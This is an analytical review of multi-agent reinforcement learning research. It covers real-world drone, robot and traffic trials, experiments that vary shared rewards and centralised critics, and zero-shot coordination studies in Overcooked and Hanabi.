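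The Delft team, MAVLAB, returned for the championship on 21 and 22 January 2026 and won the main multi-drone race. ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), a release from the organisers, credits "strong multi-agent planning" but does not describe how any team trained. The win may have come from joint training, a separate avoidance program, a cautious speed or luck.

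The Arabic Khaleej Times report *With Human Intelligence and Persistence* describes a four-drone race at the same event. All four took off on one command. Two hit gates almost at once, a third spun off course, and only one finished. This resembles the crowded first gate of the simulated races, although the report does not say whether the drones touched or disturbed one another.

The pilot MinChan Kim beat TII Racing's drone by five heats to four in the final between human and machine, after the drone struck a gate in the last heat. Kim told Khaleej Times that the air behind the other aircraft was sometimes very turbulent, and that he kept enough distance to avoid it. Aisha Al Shehhi, a researcher at the institute behind TII Racing, said that turbulence from a nearby drone can upset the sensors and make her team's drone lose control. Downwash is evidently a practical problem at racing speeds,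 and practice with other drones, real or well simulated, is one way to prepare for it.

### Football robots, scale cars and motorway traffic

Policies from multi-agent training have also controlled other machines in the real world. Geles and colleagues cite robot football and scale-car racing as earlier examples, but point out that in such systems either the machines moved slowly and collisions mattered little, or there were only two players.

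In *Learning agile soccer skills for a bipedal robot with deep reinforcement learning*, Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2024) trained small humanoid robots to play one-against-one soccer. The robots first learned separate skills, such as getting up and scoring, and then practised in simulation against earlier versions of themselves. The reward combined scoring goals with smaller incentives, such as one for moving the ball towards the goal. On real robots, the learned policy walked 181% faster, turned 302% faster and took 63% less time to get up than a hand-written controller.

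These figures compare the policy with hand-written code on skills that a robot can perform with no opponent on the pitch, so they give little evidence of what the opponents contributed. A better test would be real matches between this policy and one that had learned the same skills with the same amount of practice but had never faced an opponent. *Learning robot soccer from egocentric vision with deep reinforcement learning* (Tirumala, Wulfmeier and colleagues, 2024) later removed the dependence on external tracking by training robots to play from their own cameras, but this change does not show what the opponents contributed.

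Werner, Seyde and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic multi-team racing*, trained one-tenth-scale cars by self-play in simulation and then raced them on a real track. Unlike the drones in both earlier studies, a car in team racing can help its team by holding up a rival or letting a teammate past. To test what a shared reward contributes to this, one would train the same cars in two ways against the same opponents, rewarding them either for the team's result or for their own position, and then compare how they race.

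In the largest trial, in November 2022, researchers put controllers meant to smooth out stop-and-go waves on about 100 cars and sent them into ordinary traffic on a motorway near Nashville. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes the learned controllers, which, unlike those in the drone races, used "single-agent" algorithms. In training, one learning car drove behind a replay of recorded traffic, with simulated human drivers following it. The reward favoured low fuel use and gentle acceleration, and discouraged gaps that were too short or too long.

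The controllers thus learned to benefit the drivers around them without practising with one another. In a later paper, *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), the team estimates energy savings of 15% to 20% around the controlled cars. Traffic on an open road changes from minute to minute, so some of the savings may have other causes.

The result still shows that machines can work together without training together. A car that keeps a steady speed helps the cars behind it whether or not they are also controlled, so the cars, unlike two drones at a narrow gate, didn't need a shared convention. A comparison with controllers trained together would show whether 100 cars could save more fuel by coordinating.

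## Simulation experiments that vary the reward or the shared information

In simulation, researchers can train the same agents twice on the same task and change only who receives the reward. This separates the effect of sharing a reward from the effect of practising with other agents, which the trials with real machines could not do. The results differ sharply between tasks: pursuers needed a shared reward to learn to trap prey that moved faster than they did, but a shared reward made large groups of inspection drones fail.

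### Catching a faster prey

Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, trained simulated pursuers to catch an evader on a field where an agent that leaves on one side reappears on the other. One set trained on individual rewards and another on a shared reward, which Grupen calls "mutual". Grupen compared the two sets at a range of pursuer speeds, because slower pursuers need more teamwork, and concludes that pursuers need a mutual reward to learn sophisticated coordination.

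A simplified case shows why. Suppose an evader runs round a ring-shaped track at 2 metres a second and each pursuer runs at 1. A lone pursuer never catches it. Two pursuers approaching from opposite sides close the gap between them at 2 metres a second, whatever the evader does, so an evader between them on a 40-metre stretch has at most 20 seconds left. But only one pursuer makes the catch. If it is usually the same one, an individual reward gives the other almost nothing for closing the escape route, so it has little reason to keep doing so.

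Grupen's pursuers tended to learn strategies that left most captures to one agent. A mutual reward makes such a strategy sustainable, but it does not spread the captures among the pursuers. Grupen did that separately, by requiring that two pursuers that swap positions also swap actions.

The training method also mattered in this game. In another of Grupen's experiments, pursuers trained with a curriculum based on the speed ratio caught an evader moving twice as fast as they did. Every competing method failed once the pursuers' speed fell below 0.8 of the evader's.

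### Inspecting wind turbines

Li and Li (2026), in *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks*, studied drones that share a set of tasks. The tasks appear at random points on a square grid, as damaged wind turbines might, and each needs one to five time steps of work. Any drone can do any part of any task. A mission succeeds if the drones finish every task within 600 steps and all have enough battery left to fly home. Li and Li assume that the drones avoid collisions automatically.

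Li and Li compared an individual reward with a shared reward for drones. Each drone learned with its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action. Under the individual reward, a drone received a point for each unit of work it did itself. At the end of a successful mission, it also received a bonus for its remaining battery charge, but only if all the drones were able to return, so even this reward was partly collective.

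On a 5×5 grid with two to ten drones, the two rewards led to similar success rates, although individually rewarded drones needed fewer steps. Li and Li then enlarged the grid and the team, to 15 drones on a 6×6 grid, 20 on a 7×7 and 26 on an 8×8. Individually rewarded drones still completed nearly 100% of missions, but the success rate of drones with the shared reward dropped steeply, and their average mission ran close to the 600-step limit.

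Li and Li blame credit assignment, which the drones' random exploration may have made harder. At the end of training, each drone still chose a random action 15% of the time. In a team of ten, the chance that no drone acts randomly in a given step is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. In a team of 26, it is about 1.5%. In the larger team, a shared reward therefore almost always reflects other drones' random choices as well as a drone's own choice.

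The noise argument alone predicts that 26 drones need about 2.6 times as much experience as ten, which should slow learning but not stop it. Non-stationarity may have added to the problem, because the drones also learned from old experience. Repeating the experiment with PPO would help separate the two causes.

The individually rewarded drones handled the same large grids, so grid size alone does not explain why the shared reward failed. But when Li and Li increased the team size on a fixed grid, they stopped at ten drones, and they do not report how many training runs they did, so the team size at which a shared reward stops working is uncertain.

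### Four agents in an open world

Sharing also lowered the team's result in a much smaller group. In *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025) built a multi-agent version of Craftax, a Minecraft-style game with 22 achievements. An agent might collect wood, place a crafting table, make a pickaxe and then mine stone. It earns 1 point for each achievement, and it also gains or loses 0.1 points for each point of health it gains or loses.

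Ye and colleagues trained four agents with independent PPO for 100 million steps. The agents reached fewer achievements in total when they received their collective reward instead of individual ones, though they could still complete basic tasks. Ye and colleagues plot this result but don't state the size of the drop or the number of runs.

Ye and colleagues suggest that the shared reward gave a noisier signal, but it may also have done harm by crowding the agents. Agents with a shared reward stayed closer together, and in a separate experiment, a bonus for staying close also reduced what the agents earned from the game. Ye and colleagues attribute that reduction to less exploration and less gathering of resources. Differences in survival could also have affected the totals, because episodes lasted until every agent had died.

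The individually rewarded agents already helped one another without any incentive to do so. When an agent used a crafting table, it had placed that table itself less than 10% of the time, whereas choosing at random among the four agents' tables would have given 25%. Agents place tables for their own benefit, but the tables stay in the world for everyone to use. A shared reward adds little when agents already help one another by working for themselves.

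Total achievements fell again when Ye and colleagues introduced competition by letting agents attack one another. An attacker gained 1 point and its victim lost half a point. This result is harder to interpret because attacks also moved health from the victim to the attacker, so the experiment changed the rules as well as the reward.

### Two cooks, and a factory with its retailer

A shared reward should add little noise when there are only two agents. *MEAL* (2025) compares shared and individual rewards in Overcooked, a game usually played by two cooks who prepare and deliver meals in a cramped kitchen. The agents learned one kitchen after another, with a method that protects earlier skills from later training. With frequent rewards for useful steps, they scored 0.90 (±0.04) when they shared the reward and 0.84 (±0.08) when each earned its own. In some kitchens, the individually rewarded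 agents found a better solution for the team.

Sharing the reward changed the score by 0.06, while removing the intermediate rewards changed it by 0.71. When agents shared a reward that came only with a finished delivery, the score fell to 0.19, because random actions rarely complete a delivery. Researchers who changed both at once could easily attribute the effect to the wrong change.

*MEAL* provides evidence that sharing helps slightly, but sharing can also make a pair of agents do worse. *Sharing is caring* (2026) simulates a factory and a retailer in a period of high demand. In the collaborative version, each agent receives a penalty when the other runs out of stock, in addition to its own penalty. Over ten simulations, the supply chain as a whole did worse with this reward than with the original one, even after the scores were adjusted to be comparable.

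One possible reason is that the agents shared only part of the reward. An agent that is penalised for its partner's shortages but not for its partner's other costs may do too much to prevent shortages. The result is therefore only weak evidence against a fully shared reward. It is still good evidence that adding a plausible cooperative term to the reward can make a team perform worse.

### A bonus for balancing the load

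*Cooperative EV Charging Assignment Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach, 2026) also adds a cooperative term to the reward. Six simulated charging stations each decide whether to accept a car that asks to charge. A successful charge adds 1 point and a refusal subtracts 0.1. All active stations receive this reward in every version of the experiment, so the comparison shows the effect of adding the cooperative term, not the effect of sharing rewards.

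The bonus for station i is

$$0.2\,\frac{\bar\ell-\ell_i}{C},$$

where $\ell_i$ is the station's load, $\bar\ell$ is the average load of all six and C is a station's capacity of three cars. A station with one car, when the average is two, gets about 0.07 for accepting another.

Moumni and colleagues tested the bonus on stations that learned either by independent Q-learning or by QMIX, the value-factorisation method described earlier. When they removed the bonus, the average reward per decision rose from 0.759 to 0.809 under QMIX and from 0.561 to 0.584 under independent learning. They suggest that the bonus is redundant under QMIX because the method already takes into account how busy every station is.

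These differences are small, and each version had only one training run of 50 episodes. The bonus is also negative for a station that is busier than average, so it could lower the score directly if the score includes the bonus. The experiment does not support adding the bonus, but it is too small to show that the bonus does harm.

### Mixed rewards and schedules

A designer can also share part of the reward, or change the share during training. OpenAI Five, the team of five agents that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, used a weight called "team spirit", which works like w in the mixed reward described earlier. OpenAI raised this weight during training, so the reward went from mostly individual to fully shared. This order makes sense if new agents need a clear signal about their own mistakes, while skilled agents lose more from conflicts with teammates. Willis and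 colleagues' experiments also began with individual rewards and introduced sharing later.

*Stronger-MAS* (2025) also uses a mixed reward, in this case to train language models. Each agent receives a fixed multiple of the team's reward plus a local reward. In the simplest version, the local reward depends only on whether the agent's output has a valid format. Such a reward can hardly conflict with the team's goal, unlike a drone's reward for getting ahead.

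Thakkar, Samyal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Control for Cooperative Teams in Competitive Autonomous Racing*, built a mixture into the goal of simulated kart drivers. Two teams of two race each other. If $T_i$ is a driver's finishing time, $T_j$ its teammate's and $\bar T$ the opponents' average, the driver tries to minimise

$$T_i+\zeta T_j-(1+\zeta)\bar T.$$

At ζ = 0 the driver ignores its teammate, and at ζ = 1 the two have the same goal. At ζ = 0.5 the driver gives its teammate half as much weight as itself, which corresponds to w = 2/3 in the earlier formula.

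The most successful team combined a learned driving policy with a planner that repeatedly searched several checkpoints ahead. It won 254 of 384 races and averaged 14.93 points, compared with 224 wins and 13.20 points for a team that relied on learning alone. Its drivers sometimes slowed to block an opponent so a teammate could pass.

The formula rewards even a selfish driver for blocking, so this behaviour need not be teamwork. Suppose a block slows the driver by 1 second and one of the two opponents by 3 seconds, which raises $\bar T$ by 1.5 seconds. With ζ = 0, the driver still gains half a second relative to $\bar T$. Thakkar and colleagues never varied ζ, so their races show that planning helps but not whether the mixture does.

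A partly shared reward did not prevent clashes in another of their teams. Its drivers were trained with a reward that included the team's progress. They followed a fixed racing line, computed in advance as the fastest, and often collided with teammates because both headed for the same piece of track. Two drones that both choose the inside line at the narrow gate have the same problem.

### What a centralised critic adds

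Instead of changing the reward, a designer can give the agents more information during training. The usual way is to replace PPO's critic. In independent PPO, the critic knows only what its own agent observes. A centralised critic knows the whole state, or everything that all the agents observe. In the simplest form, the two advantages are

$$A_i^{\text{independent}}=G_i-V(o_i),\qquad A_i^{\text{centralised}}=G_i-V(s),$$

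where $G_i$ is agent i's return, V is the critic's estimate, $o_i$ is what agent i observes and s is the full state. The policy acts on $o_i$ in both cases.

Suppose a warehouse robot enters an aisle, and half the time another robot, out of sight, blocks the far end. The return is 10 if the aisle is clear and 2 if it is blocked. An independent critic predicts the average, 6, so the same decision has an advantage of +4 when the aisle is clear and −4 when it is blocked. A centralised critic receives the other robot's position as input, so it predicts 10 or 2 as appropriate and the advantage is 0 each time. The advantage averages 0 with either critic, but it takes more samples to reach that average with the independent one.

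The better critic only reduces noise during training, so the robot still cannot see round the corner afterwards. The critic also has to learn from a larger input, which usually grows with the team. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the task. In the simulated warehouse described earlier, a critic with access to the whole state made little difference with two robots but a large difference with four.

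On the StarCraft benchmark, independent PPO with a team reward matched more elaborate methods in 2020, and Zarov and colleagues note that Yu and colleagues reported a similar result in 2022. In both cases, all the agents used one network, so these "independent" learners still shared a good deal. Five units that share a network, for example, collect experience for it five times as fast as one unit would. Agents that share a network can still behave differently. Zarov and colleagues also point to hide-and-seek experiments from 2019, in which agents with shared networks and a team reward learned to divide the work.

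In the newer case of the charging stations, the method with shared information did much better. QMIX had information about all six stations during training. Over five training runs of 200 episodes each, it earned 0.776 per decision and accepted 94.0% of requests, compared with 0.578 and 72.4% for independent Q-learning.

Moumni and colleagues see this as a failure of coordination among independent learners, but their figures also fit a simpler explanation, that QMIX was a better learner. It used one neural network for all the stations, whereas each independent learner kept its own table of values. With both methods, every accepted car charged successfully. The stations evidently had room for 94% of the cars, so most of the independent learners' refusals were unnecessary. QMIX also did not spread the cars more evenly among stations. Independent PPO with a shared network would have been a fairer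 comparison.

### Watching an expert and receiving messages

Agents can also use information about others while they act. Ye and colleagues put a new agent into their open world with trained experts that placed tables it could use. The two conditions differed only in whether the agent could see the experts. It averaged 14.44 achievements when it could see them and 15.44 when it could not, a difference smaller than the reported spread of about 1.3.

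The new agent evidently did not learn by watching the experts, but it had almost nothing to gain from copying them. The experts averaged only 15.84 achievements, and an agent that could not see them came within half an achievement of that. A task that beginners rarely solve alone would be a more informative test.

In the supply chain, the retailer did worst when messages were truthful. With the collaborative reward, it scored −440 with truthful communication, −407 with false communication and −391 with none. Its best score, −363, came from a mixed arrangement. The chain as a whole did best when the factory always lied. With only ten simulations, some of these differences may be chance, but they don't support the idea that honest information automatically improves a team that is still learning to use it.

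### Learning the value of joint actions

Atif and Atif ran the most detailed test of shared information. Their central method kept a table with a value for every combination of two predators' actions, but it did worse than individual learning, as earlier sections described. In that comparison, each predator chose its action by averaging the values over all its partner's possible actions, which discards much of the information in the table, as the climbing game showed.

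Atif and Atif therefore also tested predators that both acted on the best joint action in the table. On the 5×5 grid, with fast prey and unlimited stamina, this cut the time for two captures from 40.8 steps to 23.7, and the improvement appeared in all ten runs. In the other settings on that grid it helped little or not at all, and in one it slowed the predators by 5.7 steps. On the 8×8 grid, predators that used the best joint action were 6% to 15% slower in every setting.

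The size of the table probably explains the difference. The 5×5 grid has about 280,000 states and therefore about 7 million combinations of state and joint action. The 8×8 grid has 11.3 million states and more than 280 million combinations. Training lasted 200,000 episodes of at most 200 steps each, or at most 40 million steps in total. Even if the predators had never repeated a combination, they could have tried only about 14% of the larger table.

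All values started at zero and most rewards were negative, so joint actions the team had never tried also often had higher estimated values than those it had. On the small grid, the joint action with the highest value was untried in 14% to 27% of the states the predators visited (counting repeat visits). On the large grid, it was untried in 80% to 94%, so choosing actions from the table mostly meant guessing. Atif and Atif did not vary coverage directly, for instance by training much longer on the large grid, so this explanation is likely but unconfirmed.

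They cite a 2025 comparison by de Kock, Pretorius and Shock that found a similar pattern. A centralised controller found better solutions than independent learners when it had ample experience, but lost this advantage in larger settings. Neural networks may need experience of fewer combinations than a table does, because they can generalise from tried combinations to untried ones and a table cannot.

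Faster captures are also weak evidence of teamwork. On the small grid, trained predators were usually more likely than random ones to be together at a capture, but less likely to have the prey between them. Two predators that each chase the nearest prey would produce the same pattern. The successful predators that acted on joint values gained more from hunting together than predators using the averaging rule did, but even they did not meet Atif and Atif's full definition of coordination.

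The same experiments separate the effect of a shared reward from that of the joint table. On the small grid, with equal speeds, giving individual learners their team's summed reward lengthened the chase by 3.3 steps, and the joint table added another 4.3. On the large grid, the shared reward shortened the chase by 4.9 to 10.9 steps in five of the six settings. Because predators and prey both had shared rewards in this test, a shorter chase could mean better predators or worse prey. Worse prey is the more likely explanation, given the other results on that grid.

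### Does one explanation fit?

The results may be mixed because sharing a reward helps when success requires several agents to contribute at once, but hurts when tasks can be done separately and teams are large. The table compares this explanation with the experiments that varied the reward, including those by Willis and colleagues described earlier.

| Study | Task | Agents | Effect of sharing on the team | Several agents needed at once? | Does the explanation fit? |
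|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grupen | Catching a faster evader | A team of pursuers | Necessary for sophisticated coordination | Yes | Yes |
| Li and Li, small grid | Inspection | 2–10 | Similar success, more steps | No | Yes |
| Li and Li, larger grids | Inspection | 15–26 | Success fell steeply | No | Yes |
| Ye and colleagues | Open-world game | 4 | Fewer achievements | No | Partly, since the team was small |
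| *MEAL* | Cooking | Usually 2 | Slightly higher score on average | In some kitchens | Roughly |
| *Sharing is caring* | Supply chain | 2 | Lower total | No, but each depends on the other | No |
| Moumni and colleagues | Charging cars | 6 | An added bonus slightly lowered the score | No | Not a test, since the main reward was always shared |
| Atif and Atif | Predators and prey | 2 against 2 | Longer chases on the small grid, mostly shorter on the large one | No | Unclear, since both sides shared rewards |
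| Willis and colleagues | Commons Harvest and Clean Up | 7 | Much better results | No | No |

Only the inspection drone experiment supports the part about large teams, and its grid grew along with the team. The supply chain is an awkward exception because it had only two agents and their work was closely linked. Commons Harvest is a more serious exception because its seven agents never have to act at the same moment, yet enough sharing greatly increased their harvest.

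In both Commons Harvest and the pursuit game, an individual reward leaves out a large effect on others. An agent that strips a patch of apples is not penalised for its neighbours' loss, and a pursuer that blocks an escape route earns nothing when its partner makes the catch. An inspection drone's own reward, by contrast, already counts nearly everything it contributes. Sharing rewards may therefore help when the missing effect is large enough to outweigh the added noise, whether or not the agents have to act together.

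This account fits more of the cases, but it came after the results and still needs its own test. It does not easily explain the supply-chain result, unless the problem was that the agents shared only the penalty for shortages. A good test would also keep the total reward the same and change only how it is divided. *Feedback Attribution and Representation Geometry* (2026) uses this kind of design with agents in combat, giving them either equal shares of the team's reward or shares in proportion to the damage each one deals. But damage is an imperfect measure of contribution, since an agent that draws enemy fire may help its team without dealing any.

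To test whether the need for joint action matters, researchers would have to vary how many agents are needed to succeed while keeping the rest of the task the same. Atif and Atif have written a version of their game in which every capture requires two predators, but they have not yet run it.

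## Tests with partners the agents did not train with

Most of the experiments that varied the reward scored agents alongside the partners they had trained with. These scores reflect both skill that would help any partner and arrangements that only that team knows, such as which drone takes the inside line at the narrow gate.

The harder task, called zero-shot coordination, requires agents that trained separately to work together at their first meeting. In a related problem, ad hoc teamwork, an agent usually has some time to learn about its new partners during play. Much of the evidence comes from two cooperative games, Overcooked and Hanabi, in which all players receive the same reward, so conflicting rewards cannot explain the failures.

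### How cross-play works

A researcher trains several teams with the same method, each from a different random starting point (a "seed"). The first player of one team then plays with the second player of another. For S teams, the results fill a square matrix in which $M_{ij}$ is the average score of team i's first player with team j's second player. The diagonal holds the pairs that trained together. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the average self-play and cross-play scores in effect as

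$$\text{SP}=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i}M_{ii},\qquad \text{XP}=\frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}M_{ij}.$$

Here is an invented example with three teams:

| | Second player from A | Second player from B | Second player from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player from A | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| First player from B | 4 | 20 | 2 |
| First player from C | 18 | 4 | 20 |

The self-play score is 20 and the cross-play score is 48/6 = 8, a gap of 12. However, no mixed pair scores close to 8. Teams A and C have learned nearly the same convention and score 18 together, while pairs with a member of team B average 3. Team B is unusual, and it has a large effect on the average because it appears in four of the six mixed cells. With only three seeds, a researcher could easily have trained no team like B, or three.

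A high cross-play score does not guarantee that agents can coordinate with unfamiliar partners, because all the teams may have happened to learn the same habit, such as always walking clockwise. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, and therefore also paired agents trained by different methods.

### Cooks that had never met a person

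In Overcooked, the cooking game from the previous section, the two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it for 20 points. Carroll, Shah and colleagues built this simplified version of the video game for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) to test whether agents trained with other agents can work with people.

They expected trouble because the game is cooperative. If an agent in a two-player zero-sum game has prepared for its opponent's best play, the opponent's mistakes can only help it. But in a common-reward game, an agent that relies on its partner's best move loses if the partner makes a different one. A drone's win over a human pilot in a race is therefore poor evidence that it could work with a human pilot.

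Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens, and trained two imitation models per kitchen on separate halves of the data. One model was the training partner for a PPO agent, and the other stood in for a person during tests. They also trained agents by self-play, where an agent plays with itself, and in a population of three. Both kinds of agent did very well with their training partners, but with the stand-in they struggled to match even an agent that imitated human play.

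Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each person paired with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than both other types in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the other two. This advantage was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because people learned the agents' habits and worked around them. Carroll and colleagues had left out 41 games that were incomplete or in which the person did not cooperate. With those games included, the advantage over the self-play agent fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

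*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared the imitation models used as stand-ins for people with the recorded games and found that the models did not cover the full range of human play.

In the Coordination Ring kitchen, where cooks circle a central counter, self-play agents usually expected traffic in only one direction, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way. This looks like a clash of conventions. But the imitation model also plays more randomly than a self-play partner, so agents trained with it may have done better with people simply because they had practised in more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely, but their experiments could not rule it out.

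### Relabelling the game

Hanabi depends much more on conventions. Two players build stacks of cards in five colours for a maximum of 25 points, and each can see the other's cards but not their own. They rely on a limited supply of hints, each of which points out all the other's cards of one colour or one rank.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 agents with each of four methods. In the "prediction task" in the table, an agent predicts whether each of its own cards is playable, discardable or unknown.

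| Training method | Score with training partner | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores with training partners differ by at most 0.16 points, so they don't predict the much larger differences in cross-play. In one mismatched pair of self-play agents, a hint of a particular colour meant "discard your first card" to one agent and "play your second card" to the other.

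Other-Play prevents such signals by relabelling the colours. Before each training game, the program draws a random rearrangement of the five colours for each player and applies it to everything that player observes and does. A card that is blue for one player may be red for the other. A hint that points out the partner's blue cards still works, because the partner receives a hint about red cards and the same cards are red in its version. But a private rule such as "blue means discard" fails, because the colour that arrives changes from game to game. In symbols, training looks for the policies with the highest value of

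$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))\right],$$

where φ is a random relabelling and J is the team's expected return.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the effect with ten levers. Two strangers each choose a lever and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine and earn 1 with their training partner, but agents from different runs match only one time in nine, so they earn 0.11 on average. Other-Play relabels the nine identical levers during training, so training partners have the same difficulty matching on one of them. They learn to choose the tenth lever instead, and earn 0.9 with one another even if they trained separately.

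The method assumes that the designer knows which relabellings leave the game unchanged. In Hanabi these are the 120 rearrangements of the colours, but Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, note that finding them for an arbitrary game is computationally hard. They instead trained agents in levels, with each agent learning to play with the one below it, and reached competitive cross-play scores by training all the levels at once. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) keeps the relabelling but also allows changes that alter other details of the game, provided they preserve the expected score of the best self-play teams. This also improved cross-play.

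Relabelling colours does not prevent conventions that treat all colours alike. For example, one Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

Twenty members of a board game club, none of them experts, also played with two of the bots. They averaged 15.75 points with an agent trained with both Other-Play and the prediction task, and 9.15 with an earlier self-play agent. Hu and colleagues used the same 20 decks for both bots, and the Other-Play agent scored higher on 15 and tied on two. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents trained from other seeds, so its success with similar agents did not carry over to people. The scores with people would be lower under the usual rule, which *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) follows, because it gives 0 to any game in which a team loses its last life. Here, teams kept the points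 they had already earned. They lost 45% of their games this way with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent.

### A pool of good and bad partners

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, returned to Overcooked with a method called Fictitious Co-Play. They first trained 32 partners separately by self-play, so that different partners could settle on different conventions. They saved three versions of each partner: untrained, at half its final score, and fully trained. They froze all 96 and trained a new agent to do as well as possible with partners drawn from this pool. Because the partners could not change, the new agent had to adapt to them. The league in the drone races is similar, except that its frozen policies are opponents.

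Practice with unskilled partners helped the agent more than practice with many conventions. With the weaker versions in the training pool, the agent and its partner averaged 10.6 deliveries a game when the partner was a model of a human player and 8.6 when it was untrained. Without the weaker versions, these averages fell to 4.7 and 1.0. A pool built from only four separately trained partners, with all three versions of each, still gave 8.4 deliveries, far more than a pool of 32 finished partners did.

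In a trial with 114 people, teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than teams with any of the comparison agents, including one trained with a model of human play. Participants also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent, although their preference for it over the agent trained with human data was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047). These results weaken the earlier case for collecting human data. Another comparison agent, trained in a population of 32 that all learned together, also did worse. Strouse and colleagues suggest that agents with a common reward grow alike when they train together, so a large population can still have little variety.

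A pool of training partners only helps if its members resemble the partners an agent will meet. Strouse and colleagues warn that more complicated games might need an unrealistically large pool. Some later methods deliberately make the partners more varied. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes CoMeDi, which trains partners to score poorly with one another while discouraging them from sabotaging the game. The paper's own method trains a model to generate new partners, and adjusts that model with a small amount of human data if any is available.

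### Unfamiliar situations or clashing conventions?

The success of clumsy partners fits the explanation that Carroll and colleagues had thought unlikely. An agent may fail with a stranger simply because the stranger leads it into situations that never came up in training. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button lights an odd-numbered or an even-numbered bulb, depending on the animal. Bob could always guess the animal by checking whether the bulb's number is odd or even, whichever button Alice pressed. But a Bob trained by self-play learns only about the bulbs his own Alice lights, and often fails with another Alice. A Bob trained with an Alice who presses buttons at random scores perfectly with every Alice.

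Gessler and colleagues then tested the explanation in the original five kitchens. They trained ten agents by ordinary self-play and ten by self-play from a wider range of starting situations. To collect these situations, they paired the agents in every combination, let them play, and saved every tenth state. Each agent then continued its training from the saved states, but only with itself as partner.

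| Kitchen | Ordinary: own partner | Ordinary: cross-play | Wider starts: own partner | Wider starts: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that the failures come largely from unfamiliar situations. The results in Forced Coordination support this well, since the gap there shrank from 61 points to 8. In Coordination Ring, where two directions of travel are equally good, it shrank only from 118 to 71. The experiment also may not completely separate the effect of unfamiliar situations from that of rigid conventions. An agent that starts halfway through someone else's clockwise circuit might also learn to continue it, which would make its own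 convention less rigid.

The earlier trials with people still show which agents people worked better with, but they are weaker evidence that those agents had learned to handle a partner's conventions. The Hanabi results are harder to explain by more practice in unusual positions. When one agent uses a hint to mean "discard" and another takes it to mean "play", neither can learn from such practice which meaning a stranger will use.

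The objection also applies to *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), which still evaluates a new method in the five original kitchens. A gain there may come mostly from wider experience.

### Changing the kitchen instead of the partner

If unfamiliar situations cause many of the failures, a designer could vary the task while keeping a single partner. Jha and colleagues first tried this on a small grid, where two agents must reach different target squares. Self-play agents learn a fixed assignment, such as "red goes up", which fails with a partner that learned the opposite one. Agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play can learn to take whichever target the partner leaves free, but they fail when the targets move. Jha and colleagues trained their own agents by self-play with new starting and target squares in every episode. When tested on a new layout with partners they had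 not trained with, these agents scored 0.931, compared with 0.955 for ideal play.

Jha and colleagues wrote a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ solvable Overcooked kitchens. They gave every method 3 billion training steps and kept the five original kitchens out of their own agents' training. Their agents still did better in cross-play on those five kitchens than agents that had trained on them, including agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play. On 100 new kitchens, the agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play and by E3T, a leading method for single kitchens, earned no reward.

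This is probably because a habit tied to one spot, such as "go to the third square from the left", stops working when the kitchen changes, while keeping out of a partner's way works almost everywhere. But the agent always trains with a copy of itself, so a convention that works in every kitchen, such as always passing on the left, could survive. The method also needs a program that generates solvable tasks, which is easier to write for a grid than for a real workplace. Further training in one kitchen improved cross-play there but lowered scores in new ones.

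Eighty people played with these agents in two of the original kitchens. Teams scored higher with them than with the Fictitious Co-Play agents, but lower than with E3T, which had trained in the kitchens used for the test. People nevertheless rated the agents trained in varied kitchens as more adaptable and less frustrating than the others, and collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that adapting to a person who plays poorly can lower the score. A designer may therefore have to choose between a higher score and an agent people prefer to work with.

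### Kitchens with a hidden recipe

Gessler and colleagues designed a test that wide experience alone can't solve by limiting what each cook could observe and adding a recipe that only one of them could read. In some kitchens, that cook can press a button to show the recipe to the other, for a small penalty. Self-play teams avoid the penalty by using private signals, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter. These signals fail with an unfamiliar partner, and the cooks often stall or keep delivering the wrong dish, which loses points.

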